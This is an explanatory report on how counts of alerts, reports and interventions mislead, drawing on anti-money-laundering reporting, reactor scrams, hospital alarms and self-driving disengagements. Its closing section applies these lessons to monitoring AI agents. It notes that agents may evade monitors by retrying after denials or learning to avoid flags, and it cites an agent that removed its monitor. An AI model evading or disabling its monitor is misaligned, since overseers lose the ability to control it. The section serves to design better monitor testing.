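| SARs that led investigators to contact the bank | Not given | Median of 4% | SARs at banks that record such contacts |

Both shares are 4% by coincidence. The share of alerts is the total number of SARs divided by the total number of alerts. The follow-up share is the median of the banks' own percentages, so a bank with few SARs counts as much as one with many, and banks that kept no record don't count at all. Multiplying 640,000 reports by this 4% therefore gives an unreliable estimate of 25,600 followed-up reports. The Bank Policy Institute nevertheless applied the 4% to all 640,000 reports in a later summary.

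The institute has an interest in the result, because it represents banks. *Exemptions to Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2021), its letter to regulators, describes it as a research and advocacy group representing the nation's leading banks. The surveyed banks employed over 14,000 people and spent about $2.4 billion on this work, and they would save money if regulators decided that much of it was useless. Banks should know how many SARs they filed, so those counts are probably accurate. The follow-up figure is less reliable, because it depends on each bank's records and leaves out investigators who used a report without contacting the bank.

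### Are 95% of alerts false?

People in the industry commonly claim that 90% to 95% of alerts are "false positives". The survey's counts suggest 96%, if every alert that didn't become a report was false. These figures are the share of alerts that are false, or one minus precision. The false positive rate, which is the share of legitimate activity that triggers an alert, is far lower.

Even the 96% is uncertain, because one report can cover several alerts. If each SAR drew on three alerts, about 12% of alerts would have contributed to a report. Some SARs start with a tip from branch staff rather than an alert, which would lower that share.

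The larger problem is that nobody established which alerts were false. An analyst who closes an alert has decided that the evidence doesn't justify a report, and a launderer with a good cover story may get the same decision as an honest customer. The Bank Policy Institute itself points out that a suspicious activity report doesn't prove a crime either.

Suppose a bank reviews 1,000 alerts, reports 40 and closes the other 960. Twenty of the reported alerts involve real laundering, and so do 30 of the closed ones. Counting the closed alerts as false, the bank would say that 96% of its alerts were false, close to the true figure of 95%. Yet its analysts would have dismissed 30 cases of laundering and reported only 20. The bank could discover this only by investigating some of the closed alerts in more depth.

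A high share of false alerts is normal when the monitored event is rare, but in banking each one takes up an analyst's time. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Second in a Two-Part Series on the Utility of BSA Filings* describes a Bank Policy Institute survey in which a suspicious activity report took 21.41 hours on average, about ten times FinCEN's estimate, which leaves out steps such as reviewing alerts and turning them into cases.

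The 2018 survey also covered sanctions screening, in which banks compare customers and payments with government lists of prohibited parties. The median share of true matches was 0.00004%, or one in 2.5 million. The institute's summary doesn't make clear what this is a share of. It could be everything the banks screened, which would mean sanctioned parties seldom appeared at these banks, or only the possible matches their software raised, which would mean about 2.5 million alarms for each real one.

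### What investigators do with the reports

Official figures make the reports look much better than the 4% follow-up rate does. The ABA Banking Journal (2025), citing FinCEN's review of fiscal year 2024, says more than 87% of the investigations that the tax agency's criminal arm recommended for prosecution over two years had a related filing. At the FBI, between 16% and 40% of investigations were linked to a report, depending on the crime.

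The 87% is a share of investigations and the 4% is a share of reports, so these figures don't contradict the survey. Investigators could find a filing in nearly every case and still ignore most filings.

The 87% also doesn't mean that the filings started or helped these investigations. Financial institutions filed 4.7 million SARs and 20.5 million currency transaction reports in fiscal 2024. With so many filings, investigators will often find one that concerns a suspect in a financial crime, especially if the suspect runs a business that handles cash. To judge whether the filings point towards criminals, one would need to know how often filings also concern similar people who aren't suspects.

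Currency transaction reports make up most of the total, and their number depends heavily on the $10,000 threshold the Treasury set in 1972. Reg Report's *Report recommends raising threshold for filing cash transaction reports* (2024) cites the GAO's finding that the threshold would have been $72,880 in 2023 if adjusted for inflation. Adjusting it would have eliminated at least 90% of these reports every year since 2014. The number of reports can therefore grow simply because prices rise.

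According to the same GAO review, law enforcement agencies accessed about 5.4% of the currency transaction reports in FinCEN's search portal between 2014 and 2023. This share doesn't measure precision, because an agency may find nothing useful in a report it opens, and an unopened report may become useful years later.

FinCEN has also cited its users' opinions. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that argues searches of these records should require a warrant, criticised a FinCEN report that advertised "Effectiveness +90%". The figure was the share of surveyed law enforcement officials who said they valued the data. The result is some evidence that the database is useful, but officials have little reason to object to free information.

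Better evidence would require agencies to record what became of each report they used. In 2022, the GAO found that law enforcement agencies gave FinCEN little data on how they used the reports or what effect the reports had (*Government watchdog*, ABA Banking Journal, 2022). In a later report, the GAO said that a consistent way of tracking outcomes would help agencies and Congress judge whether efforts against illicit finance work.

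Without that information, reviewers judge a SAR mostly by what they can see when a bank files it. Bloomberg Law's *Making SARs More Effective* gives clear writing and a full account of who did what, where and why as examples. A bank can do well on these measures without learning whether any of its reports helped an investigation.

### Penalties and "crying wolf"

Banks can face fines for failing to report money laundering, which gives them a reason to report more. In the model in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2011), banks monitor transactions and report suspicious ones, and the government uses the reports to choose whom to investigate. Takáts argues that if the fines are too high, banks also report transactions they find less suspicious, so each report carries less information.

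A simplified version of the bank's decision shows why. Let q be the bank's estimate of the chance that a transaction involves laundering, C the cost of filing a report and F the fine for failing to report laundering. If the authorities always discover unreported laundering, staying silent costs the bank qF on average. It therefore saves money by reporting whenever

q > C / F

A higher fine lowers the level of suspicion at which the bank reports. In the next table, filing costs $100. The bank has 100 transactions that each have a 50% chance of being laundering, 1,000 with a 5% chance and 100,000 with a 0.05% chance. Investigators have time to look into 100 reports and choose them at random.

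| Fine | Bank reports if q is above | Reports | Laundering reported | Laundering found by investigators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 10% | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| $10,000 | 1% | 1,100 | 100 | About 9 |
| $1 million | 0.01% | 101,100 | 150 | 0.15 |

With the largest fine, the bank reports all the laundering, three times as much as with the smallest. But investigators will probably find none of it, because only about 0.15% of the reports involve laundering. Someone who saw only the number of reports might wrongly conclude that the bank's vigilance or its customers' crime had increased a thousandfold.

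The result holds only if investigators can't pick out the most suspicious reports. If banks marked the 100 strongest cases, investigators would still find 50 launderers no matter how many other reports arrived. Extra reports also do less harm when investigators already have a suspect and search for that person's name. The ABA Banking Journal reports that Homeland Security personnel ran about 290,000 queries related to these reports in fiscal 2024. Dilution is a bigger danger when officials have to read reports as they come in.

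In an earlier draft, Takáts (2006) described the empirical evidence as consistent with the model. A rise in reporting after a rise in fines would fit the model, but more laundering or more transactions could also explain the increase.

Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, came closer to isolating the effect of pressure from the authorities. They used detailed data on inspections of Italian banks to compare changes in reporting at inspected banks with changes elsewhere. Inspections led banks to file more reports, particularly when the authorities followed up by intervening, and the increase wasn't limited to low-quality reports.

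That is good evidence against the view that pressure on banks produces only useless reports. It is weaker evidence against Takáts, whose argument concerns excessive fines. An inspector can show a bank which cases it has overlooked, whereas a fine for missed laundering only raises the cost of not reporting.

In June 2024 Britain's Court of Appeal reaffirmed a broad definition of criminal property, which gave lawyers another reason to expect "defensive" reports, which firms file mainly to protect themselves. Clifford Chance's *NCA Annual Report Highlights Key SAR and DAML Trends for 2023-2024* (2025) predicted more of them. But total SARs fell 0.6% to 866,616 in the year to March 2025, according to the Insolvency Practitioners Association's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2024-25 and updated SARs guidance* (2026). Firms may have needed longer to react, or a fall in other reports may have hidden a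 rise in defensive ones.

### TD Bank's unmonitored transactions

TD Bank had the opposite problem. In October 2024 its US business pleaded guilty to violating the Bank Secrecy Act, the law that requires these reports, and to conspiring to commit money laundering. According to a Department of Justice court document, the bank's automated system monitored only about 8% of transaction volume. It left out all domestic automated clearing house transfers (electronic payments such as wages and bills), most cheques and many other types of transaction. Between January 2018 and April 2024, about $18.3 trillion in transactions went unmonitored.

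According to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy*, the bank intentionally left these transactions out of automatic monitoring. It postponed or cancelled improvements to keep to what it called a "flat cost paradigm". More monitoring would have produced more alerts, and the bank would have had to pay analysts to review them.

A hypothetical bank handles a million payments, and its rules raise alerts on 0.1% of those they check. Checking every payment would produce 1,000 alerts, but checking only 8% produces 80, if those payments resemble the rest. Dividing 80 by all the payments gives an alert rate of 0.008%, which could easily be mistaken for a sign of unusually honest customers. Dividing by only the checked payments gives 0.1%, which looks normal. A reader couldn't tell from either rate that 92% of payments went unchecked.

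Coverage itself depends on the denominator. The International Compliance Association's *The high price of negligence* reports that TD Bank failed to monitor 92% of transactions by volume but 74% by value. If both figures cover the same activity, the monitored transactions were about four times as large on average as the others, and the bank could have reported the same monitoring as either 8% or 26% coverage.

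Criminals who learn which channels a bank does not monitor can use them, so the monitored 8% may have contained less than 8% of the suspicious transactions.

FinCEN found that TD Bank had wilfully failed to file SARs on thousands of suspicious transactions worth about $1.5 billion, which is less than 0.01% of $18.3 trillion. The $1.5 billion covers only the transactions that the investigation identified, and some of them may have passed through channels that the bank did monitor, so it isn't an estimate of how much suspicious money passed through unmonitored.

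TD Bank's choices also suggest that the simple reporting rule omits the chance that the authorities discover unreported laundering. If a bank expects them to discover only a share d of it, its expected fine is qdF. When d is small, the bank can save money by monitoring less, even if the official fine is enormous.

### Sampling on both sides of a threshold

A bank that monitors a type of transaction can check its alert threshold by reviewing some activity just below the threshold as if that activity had triggered an alert. Banks call this below-the-line testing, and they compare the results with those from just above the threshold.

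Suppose a bank's rule raises an alert when a customer deposits more than $20,000 in cash in a month. The bank randomly samples 300 of the 3,000 customers who deposited between $15,000 and $20,000. Analysts review these customers without knowing that they had not triggered an alert.

| Monthly cash deposits | Customers | Reviewed | Judged suspicious | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 to $25,000 (alert) | 1,000 | 1,000 | 30 | 30 |
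| $15,000 to $20,000 (no alert) | 3,000 | 300 | 6 | 60 |

The rule probably misses twice as many suspicious customers in the lower band as it finds in the upper one. The sample contained only six such customers, so the 95% confidence interval for the number missed runs from about 22 to 129. Lowering the threshold to $15,000 would add 3,000 alerts and about 60 reports, or 50 reviews per report, compared with 33 in the upper band. Whether the extra reviews are worthwhile depends on the value of a report, which banks rarely learn.

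If the bank found almost nobody suspicious in the lower band, it could try raising the threshold instead. The sample above the threshold would show how many reports the bank would lose.

Transactions just below a publicly known limit need extra attention because some people deliberately stay under it. At the banks in the 2018 survey that recorded alerts by type, 18% of alerts concerned this practice, known as structuring. A monitor that looks only at the size of each deposit will miss these customers because each deposit is under the limit.

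Below-the-line testing can't find suspicious activity far below the alert threshold, such as someone paying $3,000 into each of ten accounts under different names. It would not have revealed TD Bank's main failure either, because the bank applied no threshold to the payments it left out of its monitoring.

Supervisors therefore need to check the data as well as the rules. New York's financial regulator requires the banks it supervises to test their monitoring, including the rules' logic and the data the rules receive, before and after it goes live. Banks must also identify every source of relevant data. Without that step, a validator could approve every threshold at a bank that monitored 8% of its transactions.

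### Refused transactions in the UK

Filing a SAR does not usually stop a payment, but a UK procedure can. A firm that suspects it is about to handle criminal property can ask the UK Financial Intelligence Unit, part of the National Crime Agency, for consent, in a request known as a defence against money laundering (DAML). According to Hansard (2025), the official record of Parliament, the firm must wait for a decision but can assume consent if none arrives within seven working days. If the unit refuses, investigators have a further 31 days to act and can obtain extensions up to a total of 186 days.

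The denominator is therefore unusual in containing only transactions that a firm already suspected and wanted permission to carry out. The National Crime Agency's *SARs Annual Report 2024* gives the figures below, except for the shares and the fourth row, which are calculated from the other figures.

| | Year to March 2023 | Year to March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 74,431 | 57,081 |
| Refused at first | 1,995 (2.7%) | 2,881 (5.0%) |
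| Refused, later granted | 72 | 906 |
| Refused and not later granted | 1,923 (2.6%) | 1,975 (3.5%) |
| Refused, with assets then frozen or taken | 1,659 | 1,797 |

The refusal rate nearly doubled, which the agency credited to better requests from firms and better targeting by its own staff. Total refusals rose by 886, but refusals that the unit later reversed rose by 834, so those it did not reverse rose by only 52. Unreversed refusals still grew as a share of requests, mainly because requests fell by 23%.

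The agency says the reversals rose mostly because investigators made more use of the extra time a refusal gives them. That may be a sensible use of the power, since some of the inquiries could lead to action the agency doesn't yet record. But the reversed refusals only delayed transactions. The share of refusals that led investigators to freeze or take assets fell from 83% to 62%.

Clifford Chance also points out that the report doesn't clearly define a refusal. The firm assumes that the count includes requests turned down for lack of information. If so, the count combines refusals based on suspected crime with refusals based on missing information.

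Requests fell because the government raised the value below which banks and payment firms can carry out certain transactions without asking the unit. The limit rose from £250 to £1,000 in January 2023 and to £3,000 in July 2025. According to Hansard, firms made about 23,000 requests for transactions between £1,000 and £3,000 in 2024, of which the unit refused 182, or 0.8%.

Removing requests like these will raise the refusal rate even if nothing else changes. As a rough illustration, removing 23,000 requests and 182 refusals from the figures for the year to March 2024 would raise the rate from 5.0% to 7.9%. Firms must still report their suspicions about the smaller transactions, but they no longer have to wait for a decision.

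The 0.8% doesn't mean the other 99.2% of these transactions were innocent. The National Crime Agency notes that results depend on the value of the assets, the number of available investigators and whether the evidence would persuade a court. Investigators might reasonably let a suspicious £2,000 go because freezing it would cost more than it was worth. During the debate, Lord Davies of Gower warned that criminals might split transactions to stay under the new limit, and the government promised to keep it under review.

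The amount of money denied to suspected criminals is another measure of success, but a single case can dominate it. In the year to March 2025 the authorities denied them a record £382.6 million through these requests, 59% more than the year before. The Paypers' *UK authorities freeze GBP 383 mln in suspected criminal funds* reports that one request accounted for more than £103 million. Without it, the increase would have been about 16%. Orders to freeze or take assets rose by 15%, from 1,785 to 2,048, while requests rose by only 1%. A levy had paid for nearly 400 extra investigators, analysts and other staff, so the authorities may have acted on a larger share of criminal money even if the total had not grown.

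The authorities intend to change the mix of reports further. The National Economic Crime Centre's *NECC Annual Report 2025-2026* sets out a plan to reduce low-value compliance work and put more effort into high-impact cases. If the plan succeeds, the number of reports could fall while investigators catch more launderers.

Banks can also block customers by closing their accounts. The FCA's *Information on annual financial crime data return* (2026), from the UK's financial regulator, reports that firms ended 453,230 customer relationships for financial-crime reasons in 2024/25, ten times as many as in 2016/17. A customer whose account has closed can't trigger more alerts at that bank, so the bank's alert count may fall while the same person moves money through another bank.

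## Nuclear plants, hospitals and self-driving cars

Nuclear regulators treat an emergency shutdown as a sign of trouble in the plant, even when the shutdown works perfectly. Hospital researchers consider most alarms uninformative. For years, California published how often test drivers took over from self-driving cars, and many readers saw the figure as a measure of the software's quality.

### Demands and failures on demand

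A chemical plant might have an automatic system that opens a valve when the pressure in a vessel gets too high. Each time the pressure reaches that point, it places a demand on the system. Researchers at NTNU, a Norwegian university, describe a demand as a process state or event that requires the system to respond. If the system fails to respond, the vessel may burst, so

accident frequency = demand frequency × probability of failure on demand

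This is the missed-danger rate measured over time. The demand frequency replaces the base rate, and the probability of failure replaces 1 − R.

*SIL Determination and High Demand Mode*, by Alan King, gives an example in which a demand on a protective system occurs once in ten years, or 0.1 times a year. The system breaks about once in 25 years (0.04 times a year), and engineers test it annually. A fault can arise at any point between tests, so it goes undetected for half a year on average. The system is therefore out of action about 0.04 × 0.5 = 2% of the time, which is its probability of failing on demand. Multiplying 0.1 by 0.02 gives 0.002 accidents a year, or one in 500 years.

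If the operator tested the system only every two years, the probability of failure would double to 4% and an accident would occur every 250 years on average. But over a century the operator would see about 9.6 successful activations instead of 9.8, a difference too small to show that the risk had doubled.

The formula breaks down when demands are frequent. With 100 demands a year, it predicts two accidents a year from a system that breaks only once in 25 years. The simple multiplication assumes that engineers usually find a fault before the next demand. At 100 demands a year the next one arrives within days, so nearly every fault causes an accident, and the accident rate approaches 0.04 a year. King gives an equation that covers both situations:

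H = λ(1 − e^(−DT/2))

Here H is the accident frequency, λ is how often the system breaks, D is the demand frequency and T is the time between tests. *Partial Proof Testing Example*, from HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, limits the simple version to systems with at most one demand a year and at most two demands per test interval.

### Counting reactor shutdowns

A reactor's protection system can stop the nuclear chain reaction within seconds, which engineers call a scram. Operators can also scram a reactor by hand. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tracks unplanned scrams of both kinds, using a formula in NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024):

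indicator = unplanned scrams in the last four quarters × 7,000 / critical hours in the same period

A reactor is critical when it sustains a chain reaction. About 7,000 critical hours is a year of operation at 80% of capacity. Two scrams in 8,000 critical hours give a rate of 1.75 per 7,000 hours.

| Value | Band | Basis for the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 | Green | Normal range for the industry |
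| Above 3 | White | About 95% of plants had stayed within the limit |
| Above 6 | Yellow | Core damage becomes more frequent by about 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year |
| Above 25 | Red | Core damage becomes more frequent by about 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year |

To set the yellow and red limits, analysts raised the scram rate in computer models of several plants and calculated how much more often the core would be damaged. They used scrams as a measure of demand frequency.

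The denominator can determine which band a plant falls into. GlobalSpec reports that the NRC moved the Callaway plant in Missouri to closer oversight after it had three unplanned scrams and unusually few critical hours in 2020. Three scrams in a full year of operation would have given a value of 2.4, inside the green band. In 2000, the NRC tested a variant of the indicator in which it planned to give no value for very short operating periods. With fewer than 2,400 critical hours, a single shutdown could have pushed a plant out of green.

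The NRC also compared its original set of indicators with earlier judgements of 17 reactors. The indicators generally separated poor performers from superior ones, but did less well with average ones. Some poor performers had design problems that no indicator measured.

### A shutdown that hid a failure

On 22 February 1983, the Salem 1 reactor in New Jersey was starting up when its protection system signaled for an emergency shutdown. According to NRC's *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*, both breakers that should have triggered it failed to open. An operator shut the reactor down by hand about three seconds later. Investigators concentrated on why the operator had acted and didn't notice that the breakers had failed.

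The breakers failed again three days later. The NRC sent a team, and the plant's owner only then re-examined a computer printout from the first event and discovered the earlier failure.

A count of scrams would have included 22 February as a successful shutdown. The same can happen with an AI agent if its monitor approves a dangerous command and the user happens to stop the command. An operator who records only that no harm occurred will miss the monitor's mistake.

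Houston's *Proposed Scram Breaker Test Frequencies at Salem Unit 1* describes the owner's plan to test a key part of each breaker every 31 days by simulating an automatic scram signal. This is a proof test, an artificial demand to which the correct response is known. It finds faults without waiting for an emergency. Planted commands can test an AI monitor in a similar way.

Real scrams are too rare to establish on their own how reliable a modern protection system is. *Westinghouse Reactor Protection System*, an Idaho National Laboratory study, puts the chance of an automatic scram failing at about 1 in 45,000 for one design. By the rule of three, supporting an upper limit that low would take about 136,000 scrams without a failure. US reactors had 92 scrams in 2000, and at that rate it would take more than a thousand years to reach that number.

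The laboratory instead used a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of component failures that would disable the whole system. It attributed about 95% of the risk to common-cause failures, in which one problem disables several similar components at once. Suppose two backup systems each fail once in 100 demands. If their failures were independent, both would fail once in 10,000 demands. A shared flaw that disables both once in 1,000 demands makes a joint failure about ten times as likely, even if each system does well when tested alone.

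### Demands in chemical plants

Oil and chemical companies use a broader count. The American Petroleum Institute's *API Recommended Practice 754* (2024) divides safety indicators into four tiers. Tiers 1 and 2 cover accidental releases of material or energy, with the more serious ones in Tier 1. Tier 3 covers events that stopped short of such consequences, including demands on safety systems, and Tier 4 covers routine work such as inspecting equipment on time. Before this standard, some companies had judged their process safety by their occupational safety figures, which can be good even at a plant with badly maintained pressure valves.

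The institute collects data on Tier 1 and Tier 2 events from companies each year but not on Tier 3 events, which it considers too site-specific to compare across the industry. A plant with many sensors and cautious limits will record more demands than one with few sensors, even if the first plant is safer.

The Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Process Safety Metrics Guide for Leading and Lagging Indicators* (2022) recommends recording every demand on safety equipment, whether or not the equipment responds. This gives a company the denominator for a failure rate. The guide also counts faults that would not appear in a list of activations. In one example, inspectors found an emergency vent line completely blocked by iron scale. In another, a worker replacing a rupture disk, a thin plate designed to burst and relieve pressure, found it with its shipping cover still on.

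A rise in near-miss reports can be a good sign at first. CCPS says companies often see one after starting a reporting programme, because employees have become more aware of hazards. A company can't tell from the reports alone whether this is the reason or the plant is becoming more dangerous. It could check by comparing the reports with pressure records, which don't depend on anyone deciding to file a report.

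### Discouraging necessary shutdowns

Regulators can fine banks for missing a crime, which gives banks a reason to report too much. Reactor operators might have a reason to intervene too little, because each manual scram counts against the plant.

Some industry representatives raised this concern soon after the NRC introduced the indicator. They feared that operators might avoid a manual scram when they needed one. The NRC's *Changes to the Unplanned Scram and Unplanned Scram with Loss of Normal Heat Removal* (2000) describes an alternative the agency agreed to try, which would count any unplanned shutdown completed within 15 minutes, whatever method the operator used.

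The NRC's *Results of the Pilot Test of the Proposed Changes to the Unplanned Scrams Performance Indicator* (2002) reports that plants recorded the same eight events under the original and alternative indicators during a six-month trial. But when NRC staff reviewed the 92 scrams (rapid reactor shutdowns) from 2000, they found 13 that the alternative would probably have missed. They also concluded that the alternative would not remove the temptation to delay a shutdown, and the NRC kept the original indicator.

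The trial compared what the two indicators counted, so it couldn't show whether operators hesitated. The temptation to hesitate is probably modest, though. Automatic scrams count too, so an operator who waits gains nothing if the protection system then shuts the reactor down. A plant that runs all year can have three scrams and stay green, and the first consequence of exceeding the limit is more inspection.

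A second indicator counts scrams with complications, such as a loss of the main water supply that removes heat from the reactor. *Reactor Oversight Process Whitepaper* (Riti, 2026), written on behalf of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, argues that the NRC should abolish this indicator. Riti's reasons are that the main indicator already counts all of these scrams, that inspectors follow up every unplanned scram, and that half of the formal questions about indicators since 2022 concerned this one.

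The two indicators do overlap, but the main one gives a routine scram the same weight as one in which cooling equipment failed. When the NRC tested the second indicator on past events, it identified every scram the agency had considered significant, as long as there was enough information to apply it. If the second indicator were abolished, inspectors would still have that information, but the public would lose a simple measure of it.

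### Fewer scrams and fewer inspections

The NRC has used falling scram counts to justify lighter oversight. In *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), Michael King, the agency's executive director, reported that US reactors had averaged about half as many scrams a year since 2020 as in the first five years of the current oversight system. He acknowledged that this was not "an absolute measure of performance" and that scrams had recently risen slightly. The commissioners voted for the changes in March 2026. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*, these changes, earlier ones and proposed cuts to security inspections will together reduce baseline inspection hours by 38%.

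If scrams have halved, accidents that begin with a scram should also have roughly halved, provided the safety equipment is as reliable as before. Scram counts don't measure that reliability. King had better evidence in the number of accident precursors, which fell by about 60% over 25 years. Precursors include cases where safety equipment was degraded but had not yet been needed.

The NRC has also changed the rules for recording minor problems and expects to document fewer of them. It will need to be careful when comparing later counts with earlier ones, because a fall could come from the new rules, the reduced inspections or improvements at the plants.

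### Hospital alarms

Bedside monitors in hospitals flag problems such as an abnormal heart rhythm, and a nurse has to decide what to do. For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew and colleagues (2014) stored every alarm from 461 adults in intensive care at a San Francisco hospital over 31 days. Of the 2,558,760 alarms, 381,560 were audible, or 187 per bed per day.

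Nurse researchers then checked 12,671 of the alarms for abnormal heart rhythms against the stored recordings. They followed a written protocol, agreed with one another 95% of the time, and judged 88.8% of the alarms false.

That percentage covers only the alarms the researchers labelled, which were half a percent of the 2.5 million and all of one general type, though people sometimes apply it to all of them. Many of the other alarms were technically correct but useless, such as warnings that a harmless reading had crossed a limit set too tightly. The result also measures precision, not recall, because the researchers labelled only alarms.

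False alarms can reduce the combined recall of a monitor and the people responding to it, even if the monitor doesn't change, because a warning helps only if somebody responds. Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed nurses at a children's hospital for *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time in a Children's Hospital*. Nurses responded more slowly when they had been exposed to more alarms in the previous two hours that required no action. Alarm fatigue would explain this, although nurses with many alarms may also have been busier.

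Hospitals can remove much of the alarm noise. *Novel Approach to Cardiac Alarm Management on Telemetry Units* (Whalen and colleagues, 2014) describes a change to the default alarm settings on one unit at Boston Medical Center. Audible alarms fell from 87,823 a week to 9,967, and the researchers found no increase in cardiac emergencies.

Emergencies on a single unit are too rare for a record of timely responses to be strong evidence of safety. If a unit had ten emergencies during a trial and staff responded in time to all of them, the true share of late responses could still be as high as 26% (95% upper limit).

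*Assessment of a Targeted Electronic Health Record Intervention to Reduce Telemetry Duration* (Najafi et al., 2019) reports a randomised trial of a computer prompt that asked doctors whether patients still needed continuous heart monitoring. Average monitoring time fell from 50.0 to 41.3 hours per stay, without a significant increase in emergency calls. The hospital reduced monitoring deliberately. Fewer hours of monitoring also mean fewer alarms, so anyone comparing alarm counts before and after such a change would have to divide them by the hours monitored.

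### Disengagements in California

California required companies testing self-driving cars with a human driver to report disengagements. A disengagement was any case in which the car's autonomous mode switched off because of a detected failure, or in which safe operation required the driver to take control immediately. For the second kind, companies had to decide which takeovers had been necessary.

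Google's first report, covering 2014 and 2015, shows how a company can estimate how many driver takeovers prevented a collision. Its self-driving cars drove 424,331 miles and had 341 reportable disengagements. In 272 the system detected a failure, and in the other 69 the driver took over for safety. Google replayed those 69 in a simulator and concluded that 13 of the takeovers, about one in five, had prevented a collision. That figure depends on the simulator correctly predicting how the car and everyone around it would have behaved if the driver had not taken over.

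For 2018, Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, reported about 11,000 miles per disengagement, and Apple reported about 1.1. Apple's software may well have been worse, but we can't tell by how much from these figures, because companies tested on different roads, gave drivers different instructions and applied the definition differently. A company could improve its figure by driving easier routes or by telling drivers to wait longer before intervening, which is a more dangerous version of the problem with manual scrams.

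The reports also became less relevant as companies removed the drivers. A car with nobody at the wheel has no driver to take over, and the reporting rule covered testing but not commercial passenger services. In April 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles proposed replacing disengagement reports with more specific reports on events such as system failures and cars stuck in traffic. Since 2021, federal regulators have separately required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems.

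*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2025) uses crash reports to compare Waymo's cars with human drivers. The cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would be expected to have over the same distance in the same areas. They also had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries (95% confidence interval 39% to 99%).

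Waymo researchers worked on the study, and its results depend on how they built the human benchmark. People don't report every minor crash to the police, so the researchers had to estimate the missing ones. This is less of a problem for serious injuries, where even the cautious end of the interval favours Waymo. Even if the study has other flaws, a crash rate measures the outcome people care about, and its definition doesn't depend on when drivers choose to take over.

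### How many miles are enough

Deaths are much harder to compare because they are so rare. In *Driving to Safety*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show with 95% confidence that they are as safe as human drivers. Their first calculation uses the rule of three, which applies when no deaths occur. The US had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven, and dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles.

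| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed if none occur | Miles needed to estimate the rate to within 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 8.8 billion |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 125 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 51 million |

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. The fleet would have to drive about 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years, to show that it had 20% fewer deaths than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before the cars went on sale.

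The 56.7 million miles in the Waymo comparison are enough to draw many conclusions about injuries, but they are only about a fifth of the distance needed to draw conclusions about deaths, even if none occurred. A larger fleet can cover the distance faster, but this exposes the public to the risk under study. The company will probably also update the software many times along the way, which raises the same problem as combining the safety records of successive AI models.

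### Applying these methods to AI agents

All three fields make progress by keeping a second record that doesn't depend on the intervention count. Engineers test breakers, nurse researchers reread heart recordings, and regulators collect crash reports. AI developers can do something equivalent with planted commands and audits, but they can't expect the results to be as precise.

A breaker receives nearly the same demand each time, so if it opens in 1,000 tests, an engineer can reasonably expect it to open next month. A language model that blocks 1,000 planted deletions may still approve one that the user appears to have authorised. Excess pressure is also dangerous whoever caused it, while the same deletion can be harmless or disastrous depending on what the user authorised.

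Idaho National Laboratory could build its estimate from a list of components and the ways they fail, but nobody has a comparable list for the mistakes of a neural network. The lesson about common causes still applies, since multiplying the miss rates of two monitors based on the same model would make the pair look much safer than it is.

An AI agent can adapt to its monitor by trying another route after a denial or by learning in training to avoid being flagged. In these older fields, people can adapt, as the concern about manual scrams shows, but the hazard doesn't. A patient's heart, for example, doesn't change its rhythm to avoid an alarm.

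The demand model fits AI monitoring best when a monitor has stopped working altogether, as happened when one of OpenAI's agents removed a monitor during a software migration. Suppose agents on an unmonitored workload attempt two dangerous actions a day. If the operator tests the monitor every 30 days by sending a harmless command that it should always block, an outage will last 15 days on average and let through 30 dangerous actions. Testing every day reduces the average to one dangerous action per outage.
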